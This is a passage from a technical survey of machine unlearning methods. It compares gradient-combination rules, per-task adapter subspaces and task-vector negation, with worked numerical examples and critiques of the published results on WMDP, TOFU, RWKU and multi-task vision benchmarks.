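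The order of operations also matters. If a retain loss is added to the forgetting loss before GRU is applied, the combined gradient is (−1, 2), which doesn't conflict with r, so GRU leaves it unchanged. PCGrad removes the conflict before adding r, which gives (1, 3). This may partly explain a comparison by Xiao and colleagues on WMDP biology, in which NPO with a retain loss scored 42.1 on MMLU with GRU and 55.4 with PCGrad. However, the GRU model had also forgotten more, with a biology score of 26.2 against 32.9.

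### Setting a limit on the damage

A trained model usually has little retain loss left to reduce. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, argue that a rule which insists on improving both tasks will therefore forget too little. Their method, EUPMU, allows the retain loss to rise by a chosen amount. At each step it looks for the d that maximises

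f · d − ½‖d‖², subject to r · d ≥ −ε

The tolerance, ε, is the fastest rise in retain loss that the engineer will accept. The solution is

d = f + λr, where λ = (−r · f − ε)/‖r‖², or 0 if that is negative

With zero tolerance, λ is 1 in the example and d is (−1, 2), the same as GRU's. With a tolerance of 1, λ falls to 0.8 and d becomes (−1.4, 1.8). Its dot product with r is −1, the maximum harm allowed, and its dot product with f rises from 5 to 6. At a tolerance of 5, the limit has no effect and d is f. If the gradients were directly opposed, a method would stop forgetting with zero tolerance but continue with a positive one.

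Calculating λ exactly takes two backward passes, so EUPMU estimates it from the losses. After each step it measures how much the retain loss changed on the same batch, then updates

λ ← λ − β[(R before − R after)/η + ε]

If the retain loss rose faster than the tolerance allows, λ increases and the next step gives retention more weight. If it rose more slowly, λ decreases. The model then needs only one backward pass, on G + λR, plus an extra evaluation of the retain loss.

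Zhou and colleagues compared these options on an image classifier that had to forget one class of CIFAR-10. Running time is in the units they report.

| Method | Accuracy on new images (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.7 | – |
| Plain sum | 91.0 | 15.7 |
| PCGrad | 92.7 | 27.7 |
| Exact λ | 93.7 | 27.7 |
| EUPMU | 94.3 | 18.4 |

EUPMU took 17% longer than the plain sum, while PCGrad took 76% longer. EUPMU also did slightly better than the version that computes λ exactly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the exact λ changes abruptly with every batch while EUPMU's estimate changes gradually. They tested image classifiers and image generators but no language models.

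They prove that the total rise in retain loss stays roughly within the sum of the tolerances, each multiplied by its step size. They also prove that, for convex losses, EUPMU converges to a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other model does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. The second guarantee is weak by itself, since a model that has forgotten nothing can also be Pareto optimal, as Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*.

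### Choosing parameter by parameter

Projection treats the gradient, or one module's share of it, as a single vector. Xiao and colleagues' own method, sign-align gradient optimization (SAGO), handles each parameter separately. It uses the value from f where f and r have the same sign, and the value from r where their signs differ.

In the example, the first parameter's gradient is −3 for forgetting and 2 for retention, so SAGO uses 2. The second parameter's gradient is 1 for both, so SAGO uses 1. The combined gradient, (2, 1), is identical to the retain gradient, so their cosine similarity is 1. But its dot product with the forgetting gradient f is −5, so this step undoes forgetting.

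A real network has millions of parameters, and the two gradients agree in sign on many of them. In the cybersecurity test, SAGO's combined gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the retain gradient and 0.17 with the forgetting gradient. The corresponding figures were 0.52 and 0.29 for PCGrad, and 0.42 and 0.50 for the plain sum. SAGO therefore made progress on forgetting, though less directly than the other two methods.

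SAGO guarantees that no parameter moves against the sampled retain gradient. Unlike GRU's guarantee, this one still holds when the optimiser rescales each parameter's step, but momentum carried over from earlier steps could break it. SAGO needs two backward passes, as PCGrad does.

Xiao and colleagues also say that SAGO's result is always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's, which is not true in general. If r were (1, 1) and f were (−1, 0.1), PCGrad would give (0.45, 1.55), which has a cosine of 0.88 with r. SAGO would give (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.77, because it replaces the second component of r, 1, with the much smaller 0.1 from f.

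The main results come from removing WMDP's biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The table shows the runs that used SimNPO as the forgetting loss. The last column gives the share of its original MMLU knowledge that the model retained, corrected for guessing.

| Update | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 100% |
| Plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 5% |
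| PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 90% |
| SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 93% |

Xiao and colleagues divide the raw scores instead, which gives 45%, 94% and 96%. The plain sum left almost none of the model's general knowledge that MMLU could detect, but the 45% figure makes it look as if nearly half was preserved.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the conflict, which PCGrad already does. SAGO outscored PCGrad by 0.4 to 1.2 points across three forgetting losses and two subjects. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, since the standard error for two MMLU scores in Tang and Khanna's experiment was about 0.6 points, but SAGO was ahead in all six comparisons.

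The gap was wider on RWKU, where Llama-3-8B had to forget 50 famous people at once. Scores should be low for the forgotten people and high for neighbouring facts. Each cell gives the result for the plain sum, then PCGrad, then SAGO.

| Forgetting loss | Forgotten people | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.7 → 2.3 → 3.9 | 15.5 → 18.8 → 32.1 |
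| NPO | 8.9 → 3.0 → 5.4 | 13.1 → 28.4 → 41.7 |
| SimNPO | 9.0 → 13.3 → 12.9 | 44.9 → 53.5 → 56.9 |

With SimNPO, forgetting weakened somewhat as retention rose, so part of the retention gain may come from less aggressive unlearning. With gradient ascent and NPO, PCGrad and SAGO each improved both forgetting and retention compared with the plain sum of the gradients. SAGO's forgetting was slightly weaker than PCGrad's there, but its retention was much better.

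Xiao and colleagues conclude that reshaping the gradients matters more than rebalancing the losses. Their results only partly support this, because they matched the methods on forgetting before comparing retention. A collapsed model scores near 25% on WMDP regardless of what it was meant to forget, so matching the plain sum's 26.1% is weak evidence of selective forgetting. A plain sum with weights chosen to avoid the collapse would be a fairer comparison. Bu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in language and vision in which a weighted sum did at least as well as more elaborate multi-task methods.

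### Protecting examples one at a time

All of these rules use the average retain gradient, which can hide conflicts between individual examples. Suppose r = (2, 1) is the average of two gradients, (3, 0) from a depth label and (1, 2) from an action label. GRU's update, (−1, 2), has a dot product of −3 with the depth gradient and 3 with the action gradient, so the average loss stays level while depth estimation gets worse.

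Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, address this with OrthoGrad, which makes the forgetting gradient perpendicular to the gradient of every retained example in the batch. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, turns those k gradients into perpendicular directions q₁ to qₖ, each of length 1. The method then removes everything that f shares with them:

f⊥ = f − (f · q₁)q₁ − … − (f · qₖ)qₖ

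The final update is αr + (1 − α)f⊥, where α sets the balance between retaining and forgetting. To first order, the forgetting term can't change the loss on any example in the batch.

In the two-parameter example, the depth and action gradients together cover every direction, so f⊥ is zero and the model can't forget. A large network has far more parameters than a batch has examples, which leaves many directions free. OrthoGrad is still stricter than GRU, because it also removes parts of f that would have lowered the retain loss.

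Shamsian and colleagues tested the idea on Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model that had to stop transcribing one speaker. The table gives the share of other people's words that the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of the speaker to forget, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.1 |
| Projection against the average gradient | 29.4 ± 14.1 |
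| Projection against each example | 26.9 ± 0.6 |
| Average gradient, adapter only | 41.2 ± 25.7 |
| Each example, adapter only | 16.4 ± 0.3 |
| Each example, adapter and retain gradient | 14.0 ± 0.6 |

Without a low-rank adapter, protecting each example made the results much more consistent but barely improved the average. With an adapter, the same protection cut the error rate by more than half. Adding the retain gradient improved the results further, but by a smaller amount.

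The test counts a high error rate on the chosen speaker as success, and the finished model got 98.5% of words wrong in new recordings of that speaker. A model retrained without the speaker's data would probably transcribe those recordings about as well as any other stranger's, so this experiment tests suppressing an ability more than removing data.

OrthoGrad needs a separate gradient for every retained example in the batch, which takes extra memory and time. It took 2,657 seconds to remove randomly chosen images from a large ImageNet classifier, compared with 1,105 for GDR-GMA, which projects average gradients. Training only an adapter cut the computation per step by about 40%.

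### Giving both gradients equal weight

Bu and colleagues deal with differences in length more directly. Their method, NGDiff, scales both gradients to length 1 before adding them:

d = r/‖r‖ + f/‖f‖

In the example, d is about (−0.05, 0.76), and its cosine with each gradient is 0.38. Making f ten times as long would not change d. A small enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

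NGDiff also chooses the step size automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss slightly ahead of the current position and slightly behind it, fits a parabola to the results, and uses the step size at its lowest point. These measurements need no backward passes, so most of the computation still goes into the two separate gradients.

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, NGDiff reduced word-for-word recall of the forgotten answers from 1.00 to 0.002 and scored 0.72 on the retained ones. An equally weighted plain sum of the two gradients reduced recall about as much, to 0.011, but scored only 0.32 on the retained answers. Part of this advantage comes from NGDiff's automatic step size. On a smaller model, Phi-1.5, NGDiff scored 0.61 on the retained answers with a manually tuned step size and 0.75 with the automatic one.

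Equal weighting has a drawback when the retain loss is already close to its minimum. The true retain gradient is then tiny, so much of the gradient measured on a batch is sampling noise. NGDiff still scales this noisy gradient to the same length as the forgetting gradient.

Wu and Harandi, in *MUNBa*, start from game theory. They treat forgetting and retention as two players who must agree on an update of limited length, and take f · d and r · d as the players' gains. The economist John Nash's solution to such a bargain maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently

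log(r · d) + log(f · d)

The answer has the form d = ar + bf, where a and b satisfy

a‖r‖² + b(r · f) = 1/a
b‖f‖² + a(r · f) = 1/b

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that a‖r‖ equals b‖f‖. Each gradient therefore contributes the same length, just as in NGDiff, and the solution simplifies to

d = (r/‖r‖ + f/‖f‖)/√(1 + cos φ)

where φ is the angle between r and f. In the example this is about (−0.10, 1.41). With two tasks, Nash bargaining thus points in exactly the same direction as NGDiff. The methods differ in how far they move. NGDiff's d gets shorter as the conflict grows, whereas MUNBa's always has length √2, which keeps the model moving at full speed through severe conflict.

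Wu and Harandi prove that their method, MUNBa, lowers both the forgetting and retaining losses at every step if the step size is small enough. They tested it on a face classifier that had to forget a tenth of its 307 people. Across four measures, the resulting model differed from a retrained one by 0.10 percentage points on average, compared with 0.39 for the next best method. The advantage was narrower when a classifier had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, with an average difference of 0.97 points for MUNBa and 1.24 for SalUn. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that MUNBa is slower than some alternatives and sometimes fails.

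### Which goal should come first

These formulas reflect a disagreement about what unlearning is for. Xiao and colleagues call retention the primary task and allow forgetting only where it does no harm. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that forgetting should come first, because incomplete removal is unacceptable when the law requires a company to remove personal data. They would use whatever capacity remains to preserve the model's other abilities.

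Their method, BLUR, writes this as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. Among all the models that minimise the forgetting loss, it looks for the one with the lowest retain loss. Each update keeps the forgetting gradient whole and removes the conflicting part of the retain gradient:

d = γf + r − (r · f / ‖f‖²) f

With γ = 1, the example gives (−2.5, 2.5). Its dot product with f is 10, the same as without the retain gradient, and its dot product with r is −2.5.

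The table puts the rules in order, from the most protective of retention to the most committed to forgetting.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Cosine with r | Cosine with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGO | (2, 1) | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| PCGrad, adapted | (1, 3) | 0.71 | 0 |
| NGDiff | (−0.05, 0.76) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| MUNBa | (−0.10, 1.41) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Plain sum, GRU, EUPMU (ε = 0) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.71 |
| EUPMU (ε = 1) | (−1.4, 1.8) | −0.20 | 0.83 |
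| BLUR (γ = 1) | (−2.5, 2.5) | −0.32 | 0.89 |

An engineer can move most of the rules some way along the scale by changing the weights, so the stated priority matters less than the settings. For example, BLUR with γ = 0.5 also gives (−1, 2).

Reisizadeh and colleagues use an example with a single parameter θ. The retain loss is (θ − 2)², and the forgetting loss is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is minimized anywhere between −1 and 1. Putting forgetting first gives θ = 1, the value in that range closest to 2. They point out that a weighted sum of the two losses may give a different answer, but it does so only if the weight on forgetting is below 1. The example therefore supports careful tuning of the weight as much as a new formulation.

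The BLUR paper proves that the method's forgetting gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that the losses and gradients are bounded. The proof therefore doesn't cover gradient ascent, whose loss is unbounded, and requires a forgetting loss such as NPO's.

They also considered giving retention priority in the bi-level problem, but rejected it as a poor choice on the datasets they tried. *BLADE* (2026) adopts a version of that reversed order. It runs several training steps on retain data for every forgetting step, and penalises the forgetting step if the retain loss exceeds a fixed budget. It justifies this order on optimisation grounds, arguing that the inner problem gets more steps and so suits retention, which needs constant repair.

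The published scores don't establish which method is better. On TOFU, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget a tenth of the fictional authors in the dataset, BLUR raised NPO's forget quality from 0.08 to 0.91 and its general performance from 0.51 to 0.55. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who created BLUR, also combined it with RMU's losses to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge, and reported that MMLU fell from 58.1 to 57.0. When Xiao and colleagues, a rival group, ran the same combination on biology, MMLU fell from 59.8 to 53.5. Corrected for guessing, BLUR kept 97% of the model's MMLU knowledge in the first test and 82% in the second. SAGO kept 93%, so whether it beats BLUR depends on which BLUR result one accepts.

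EUPMU and MUNBa also have nearly the same results on a shared test, in which an image generator forgets one of ten classes at a time. Both removed the chosen class almost completely. The average FID for the other classes was 1.03 with EUPMU and 1.20 with MUNBa (lower is better), and both papers report 1.22 for SalUn.

Reisizadeh and colleagues are right that a deletion request isn't optional, but meeting it doesn't require minimising the forgetting loss. Pushing that loss below a retrained model's level harms other tasks for no benefit. SAGO has the opposite weakness, because its rule doesn't guarantee that the model forgets enough. A deletion request is closer to a fixed requirement, which suggests setting a minimum for forgetting and protecting retention as far as that minimum allows, as Chen and colleagues' HAMU-Q does. EUPMU's limit on damage suits a developer who can accept partial removal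 but not the loss of other abilities.

### What the retain gradient leaves out

Each rule protects only the abilities that the sampled retain gradient represents. Suppose the model has another ability, missing from the retain data, whose gradient is (0, −1). Every combined gradient in the table above has a positive second number, so each update makes that ability worse, including SAGO's, despite its cosine of 1.

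The RWKU results fit this explanation. Xiao and colleagues used Wikipedia pages about 50 other people as retain data, and tested the model on facts close to the people it had to forget. The best score on these neighbouring facts was 56.9, only two-thirds of the original 85.1. On WMDP, the same method kept 93% of the original score on MMLU, which tests much broader knowledge. The models and scores differ between the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

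OrthoGrad shows a similar weakness when the original retain data is missing. Shamsian and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then made it forget randomly chosen images, using ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes as retain data. Accuracy on new images fell from 82.0% to 68.4%, which was still the best result of any method they tested. When they used an ImageNet classifier's own training images as retain data, its accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 67.6%. The two classifiers had different training data, so the substitute data may not account for all of the difference.

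Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends critically on its retain data, and propose a variant that needs none. For each example to forget, it calculates how the weights would change if the model trained further on that example. It adjusts this change to avoid harming the other examples in the forget set, then subtracts the average of the adjusted changes from the weights. After Llama-2-7B forgot a tenth of TOFU's invented authors this way, it scored 0.47 on general performance, compared with 0.29 for NPO without retain data and 0.63 originally. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because the other invented authors can't represent everything a language model knows.

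In a multi-task model, the engineer knows which tasks need protection and can sample all of them. Projecting the forgetting gradient against the gradient for each retained part separately, instead of against their average, would stop a gain in one part from hiding a loss in another, but it requires computing a separate gradient for each part.

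## Confining the update to one task's part of a shared adapter

Huang and colleagues' method protects each part of the retain set separately. Unlearning changes only a single low-rank adapter that all the tasks share. The method limits each task's updates to a few directions inside the adapter, then removes from the forget gradient whatever overlaps with the gradients of the retained parts.

### A subspace for each task

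The adapter in Huang and colleagues' experiments has rank 16. The matrix A compresses a layer's input to 16 numbers, and B expands them again. Each task gets a subspace of this 16-dimensional space, given by a matrix U whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The matrix

P = UUᵀ

is a projector, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and deletes the rest. The method replaces a task's gradients for A and B with

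P∇A and (∇B)P

so that the task changes the adapter only along its own directions.

The method adjusts the subspaces as it runs, with a penalty of ‖UₜᵀUᵤ‖² for each pair of tasks t and u, which is zero when their subspaces are perpendicular. Three subspaces of equal size can be mutually perpendicular within 16 dimensions only if each has at most five dimensions. Huang and colleagues don't report the size they used. *TrustErase* (2026) warns that a shared low-rank space eventually fills up, so with 1,000 or more unlearning tasks, some gradients begin to conflict.

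Tasks are kept separate because a low-rank adapter has little room to keep their updates from conflicting. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 125-million-parameter language model on three tasks. Separate adapters scored 89.9 on average, and a shared one scored 88.4. Removing conflicts between the tasks' gradients raised the shared adapter's score to 89.6. The gain was largest at rank 4 (1.3 points) and smallest at rank 32 (0.7), as one would expect if lack of room causes the conflict.

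*Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* reports that tasks share knowledge in an adapter's strongest directions, and that forcing every direction apart disrupts this shared knowledge. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) found no tangible benefit from making adapters perpendicular when merging them. Neither result concerns unlearning, but both are reasons to test whether separate subspaces separate the tasks.

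Huang and colleagues prove that two tasks' gradients barely overlap after the method projects each into its own subspace. This doesn't guarantee that a step for one task leaves the other's loss unchanged. Suppose a rank-4 adapter assigns its first three dimensions to identification and its fourth to depth. For a single input feature, A's gradient is a list of four numbers. If the forget gradient is (1, 2, 2, 1) and the depth gradient is (0, 1, 0, 2), projecting each into its own subspace gives (1, 2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), whose dot product is zero.

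But the depth head uses the output of the whole adapter, so its loss depends on all four numbers. Moving along (1, 2, 2, 0) raises the depth loss at a rate of 2, which is the dot product of this direction and the full depth gradient. The method therefore relies on its other component, which compares the forget gradient with the retain gradients, to protect depth.

### One iteration

Suppose the operator is removing the identification labels on the woman's two photographs. At each iteration, the method draws a batch from the forget set and one from each part of the retain set. It computes the four gradients and, according to the published pseudocode, projects them all with the same P, in this case the one for identification. The fourth number then disappears from each gradient:

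| Labels | Gradient | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Her photographs, identification (forget) | (1, 2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Other photographs, depth and action | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Other photographs, identification | (−1, 1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Her photographs, depth and action | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |

Using the same projector matters because a depth gradient projected into depth's own subspace would not overlap with the forget gradient, leaving the method nothing to remove.

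The method now takes each retain gradient r in turn and updates the forget gradient g:

g ← g − [(g · r)/(‖r‖² + ε)] r

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The order is the one in the table:

1. Removing the overlap with depth and action on other photographs turns (1, 2, 2) into (0, 2, 2).
2. Removing the overlap with identification on other photographs gives (1, 1, 2).
3. Removing the overlap with depth and action on her photographs gives (1, 0, 2).

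This is finer than GRU's single average gradient but coarser than OrthoGrad's separate gradient for each example. Like OrthoGrad, it discards changes that would have helped the retained data.

The method then adds the three retain gradients. It moves the adapter down that sum with a weight of 1 and up the adjusted forget gradient with a weight of 0.1. It does the same for B, then adjusts the subspaces to reduce the penalty. When unlearning ends, the engineer adds BA to the layer's original weights. For a full-task request, the method goes through every task in turn, but the retain set has only one part, so each task has only one overlap to remove.

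### How a later projection undoes an earlier one

The final forget gradient, (1, 0, 2), has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0, 0), the gradient for depth and action on other photographs. The dot product was also 1 before step 1, which reduced it to 0. Step 2 then brought it back to 1 by subtracting (−1, 1, 0).

This can happen whenever the retain gradients aren't perpendicular to one another. The result is certain to be perpendicular only to the last gradient in the order, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Reversing the order in the example gives (0, 0.5, 2), which protects depth and action on other photographs but slightly harms the other two parts. Huang and colleagues call their order a practical choice and don't report testing any other. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order at every step, which avoids always favouring the same task but doesn't prevent the problem.

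PCGrad has a similar weakness. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) shows that with more than two gradients, PCGrad's result can still conflict with one of them, even when averaged over random orders. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a version that repeats the projections until no conflict remains. In the example, a second pass gives (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to all three retain gradients. OrthoGrad's QR decomposition would give the same result in one calculation.

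Either remedy should weaken forgetting only slightly. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a five-dimensional subspace lets A alone change in 5,000 independent directions, and the three retain gradients rule out at most three of them. Training on the retained labels may also repair some of the harm, since the retain gradients have ten times the weight.

The optimiser is another source of leakage. Huang and colleagues use AdamW, which can turn a projected gradient into a step that is no longer confined, as with GRU. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Continual Learning* when teaching a small language model eight examples. They projected the gradient to protect most directions in the model's weight matrices, then passed it to Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The protected directions still received 69% of the total weight change.

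The projection still helped, as the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72 with it and 13.0 without it. When Chavan and colleagues projected Adam's step instead of the gradient, nothing leaked and the loss rose by only 0.13.

*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the leakage. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. If a method halves the gradient in a protected direction, the divisor also halves, and the step returns to roughly its original length. On a difficult sequence of eight kinds of text, four projection methods reduced the loss of earlier abilities only from 13.2 to between 12.5 and 12.8. A version that calculated the divisor from the unmodified gradient and adjusted the strength of protection during training reduced it to 9.4.

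Both experiments concern learning new material, so the leakage in unlearning could be larger or smaller. For example, if each task's subspace consisted of whole rows of A, the deleted entries would be exactly zero and Adam's rescaling would leave them at zero. Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the adapter's final change stayed inside the intended subspaces.

### How single-task methods fail on a shared model

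The experiments use the NYUv2 room photographs described earlier and PASCAL, a set of photographs with labels for classifying them and locating the objects in them. For each set, Huang and colleagues trained one model on all of that set's tasks, with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, as the shared backbone. They then removed labels from a randomly chosen tenth of the photographs.

They compared their method with NegGrad+, Fisher, Influence, SSD, OrthoGrad and SCRUB, which trains the model as a student with the original as its teacher. Every method had access to the same 10% sample of the retained photographs. They repeated the comparison with ten randomly chosen sets of photographs to forget and averaged the results.

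A request to remove only the classification labels from PASCAL shows both kinds of interference. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Method | Locating objects in the same photographs | Classifying other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.418 | 0.916 |
| Fisher | 0.429 | 0.863 |
| Influence | 0.313 | 0.816 |
| SSD | 0.385 | 0.867 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.389 | 0.972 |
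| SCRUB | 0.384 | 0.983 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.541 | 0.970 |

OrthoGrad and SCRUB preserved classification well on photographs outside the request, but both reduced the score for locating objects in the photographs with removed labels by more than a quarter. Only Huang and colleagues' method avoided that loss, but its location score on photographs outside the request fell from 0.514 to 0.457.

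Part of this advantage may come from the data, because the new method trains directly on the location labels of the affected photographs at every iteration. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the existing methods also received those labels. If the existing methods didn't, the comparison tests the choice of retain data as much as the way of combining gradients.

Training on those labels may also reduce privacy. When the method removed only the surface labels from NYUv2, the membership attack became slightly more accurate on the other tasks for the same photographs. Its score rose from 0.972 to 0.986 for outlines and from 0.627 to 0.657 for depth estimates. A person who withdrew a photograph from one task could therefore become a little easier to detect in the training data for the others.

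The existing methods failed in different ways on NYUv2. SSD damaged every task almost regardless of the request. When it removed only outline labels, the depth score on the same photographs fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Fisher kept much of the damage within the target task but damaged that task severely. When it removed only depth labels, the depth score on retained photographs fell from 0.86 to 0.29, while the outline score barely changed.

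These methods are not always destructive. When Shamsian and colleagues used SSD to remove a whole class from an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell to zero on that class and only from 81.1% to 80.9% on the overall test set. However, forgetting a whole class is usually the easier request.

### Results on the Unlearning Impact Score

Huang and colleagues' method had the lowest UIS on all seven requests. The table compares it with the best existing method for each request and with the original model before unlearning. The original model's scores come from applying the UIS formula to its published results.

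| Labels removed | Unchanged model | Best existing method | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, all tasks | 72.7% | 28.6% (OrthoGrad) | 22.0% |
| NYUv2, outlines | 33.4% | 29.7% (SCRUB) | 15.4% |
| NYUv2, depth | 22.1% | 20.7% (OrthoGrad) | 12.3% |
| NYUv2, surface direction | 17.3% | 23.5% (OrthoGrad) | 12.4% |
| PASCAL, both tasks | 52.9% | 35.8% (SSD) | 22.9% |
| PASCAL, classification | 17.7% | 47.0% (SCRUB) | 17.0% |
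| PASCAL, location | 35.2% | 41.2% (SCRUB) | 19.2% |

Across the partial-task requests, the method's UIS averaged 13.4% on NYUv2 and 18.1% on PASCAL. Choosing the best existing method for each request gave averages of 24.6% and 44.1%. This comparison slightly favors the existing methods, since no single one was best for every request.

Those averages overstate the improvement because the existing methods are a weak baseline. The unchanged model would average 24.2% on the NYUv2 requests and 26.4% on PASCAL, so picking the best existing method each time was no better than leaving the model unchanged. Compared with the unchanged model, the new method's improvement is still substantial on most requests but almost disappears for classification, where it forgot too much. Its classification score on the affected photographs fell to 0.83, compared with 0.91 for the retrained model, and its score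 on new photographs also fell below the retrained model's.

### The damage that remains

Full-task unlearning on NYUv2 still harmed performance on photographs that the model was supposed to remember:

| Score | Original | Retrained | OrthoGrad | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, retained photographs | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.877 | 0.873 |
| Depth, retained photographs | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.812 | 0.856 |
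| Surface direction, retained photographs | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Outlines, new photographs | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.703 |
| Depth, new photographs | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.706 |
| Surface direction, new photographs | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.498 | 0.544 |

The method almost fully preserved depth, but its outline score on retained photographs fell from 0.935 to 0.873, slightly below OrthoGrad's. The method also forgot depth less completely than any other task, with a depth score of 0.77 on the removed photographs, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

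On PASCAL, SSD located objects in retained photographs better than the new method did, scoring 0.474 compared with 0.445. But SSD forgot less effectively, as the membership attack scored 0.61 against its object locations and 0.50 against those of both the new method and the retrained model.

For every NYUv2 request, whichever labels the method removed, the surface direction score on retained photographs fell from 0.671 to between 0.619 and 0.632. The drop should vary more between requests if conflict with particular forgotten labels were the main cause. Training on only a tenth of the retained photographs may explain some of the drop, but the experiments don't include a model that went through the same training without any forgetting.

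### Which components matter

Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the UIS on NYUv2. Two of their ablation names are easy to misread. "w/o Task" drops the target task's labels on other photographs, and "w/o Inst" drops the other tasks' labels on the same photographs. The table's first row uses the main results, which differ by up to 0.6 points from the figures published with the ablations.

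| Version | All tasks | Outlines | Depth | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.0% | 15.4% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| No task subspaces | 30.8% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| No protection for the same task on other photographs ("w/o Task") | 164.4% | 76.6% | 37.0% | 58.7% |
| No protection for other tasks on the same photographs ("w/o Inst") | – | 22.1% | 19.8% | 12.9% |
| No protection for other tasks on other photographs ("w/o Clean") | – | 23.6% | 15.5% | 14.1% |

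Dropping the target task's labels on other photographs was by far the most damaging change. When the request covered only outlines, the outline score on retained photographs fell to 0.28. The 164.4% figure for full-task unlearning is even less surprising, because those labels are the entire retain set in that case, and dropping them leaves the method with no retain data.

In these tests, protecting the other tasks' labels on the same photographs contributed much less than ordinary protection for the target task. Leaving those labels out added 7.5 points to the UIS for the depth request and 0.5 for the surface request. These labels distinguish a partial-task request from a full-task one, and protecting them is the method's most distinctive aim.

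Task subspaces lowered the UIS by 5 to 9 points on every request, but it isn't clear that the benefit comes from keeping the tasks apart. Projecting a gradient into a small subspace also makes the update smaller and limits what it can change. Giving every task the same subspace, or a random one of equal size, would show whether separation itself helps.

The ablations also can't show how much the successive projections contribute. Dropping part of the retain set appears to remove both its projection and its ordinary training signal, and no version trains on all the retained labels while leaving the forget gradient unprojected. The large effects in the table could therefore come mostly from the retain loss, which GradDiff also uses.

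### Larger requests and other models

Huang and colleagues also increased the share of NYUv2 photographs to forget from 10% to 50%. Even with half the photographs to forget, their method's UIS was only about 20% to 25%. SCRUB's exceeded 200% for three of the four kinds of request and 120% for the other, and NegGrad+'s often exceeded 50%. Those two methods failed mainly because they lost performance on retained and new photographs.

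The theory behind the method assumes that the forget set is much smaller than the retain set, but at 50%, a full-task request makes them equal in size. The method's stable performance there suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the approximation in Theorem 1.

The results also held on Swin-L, a vision transformer that processes an image in local windows. The method lowered the UIS for full-task unlearning from 31.2% to 14.6% and the average for partial-task requests from 36.0% to 11.2%. The unchanged Swin-L model would average 22.2% on those requests, about twice the method's score. However, the outline score on retained photographs fell from 0.881 to 0.822 after full-task unlearning.

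All of these comparisons use a version of the UIS that the method's creators designed. Shamsian and colleagues introduced the original UIS, which averages the change in test accuracy with the gap between accuracy on forgotten data and the original model's test accuracy. Huang and colleagues added retained performance and membership inference, and calculated a score for each task. The method often has the best score, but not on every task.

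The experiments cover only images, with two or three tasks and a label for each. Huang and colleagues name text and audio as future work. Plain text has no task labels for assigning subspaces, and a language model's skills may overlap more than outlines and depth do. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related problem for methods that project out a model's internal responses to harmless text. It is still unknown whether these methods leave enough room for unlearning when the harmless text is close to the dangerous subject.

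## Subtracting a task from the weights

The methods described so far change a model by following gradients. Others edit the weights directly, by measuring how training on a task moved them and then moving them in the opposite direction.

### Task vectors and negation

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022. To make a model lose a task, the engineer first trains a copy of the model to do that task better. If the original weights are θ₀ and the copy's are θₜ, the task vector is

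τ = θₜ − θ₀

and the edited model has the weights

θ₀ − ατ

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. For example, if training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, its entry in τ is 0.08, and subtracting half the vector lowers the weight to 0.46. Researchers call this step negation. It needs data only for the unwanted task, although choosing α usually requires some retained data as well.

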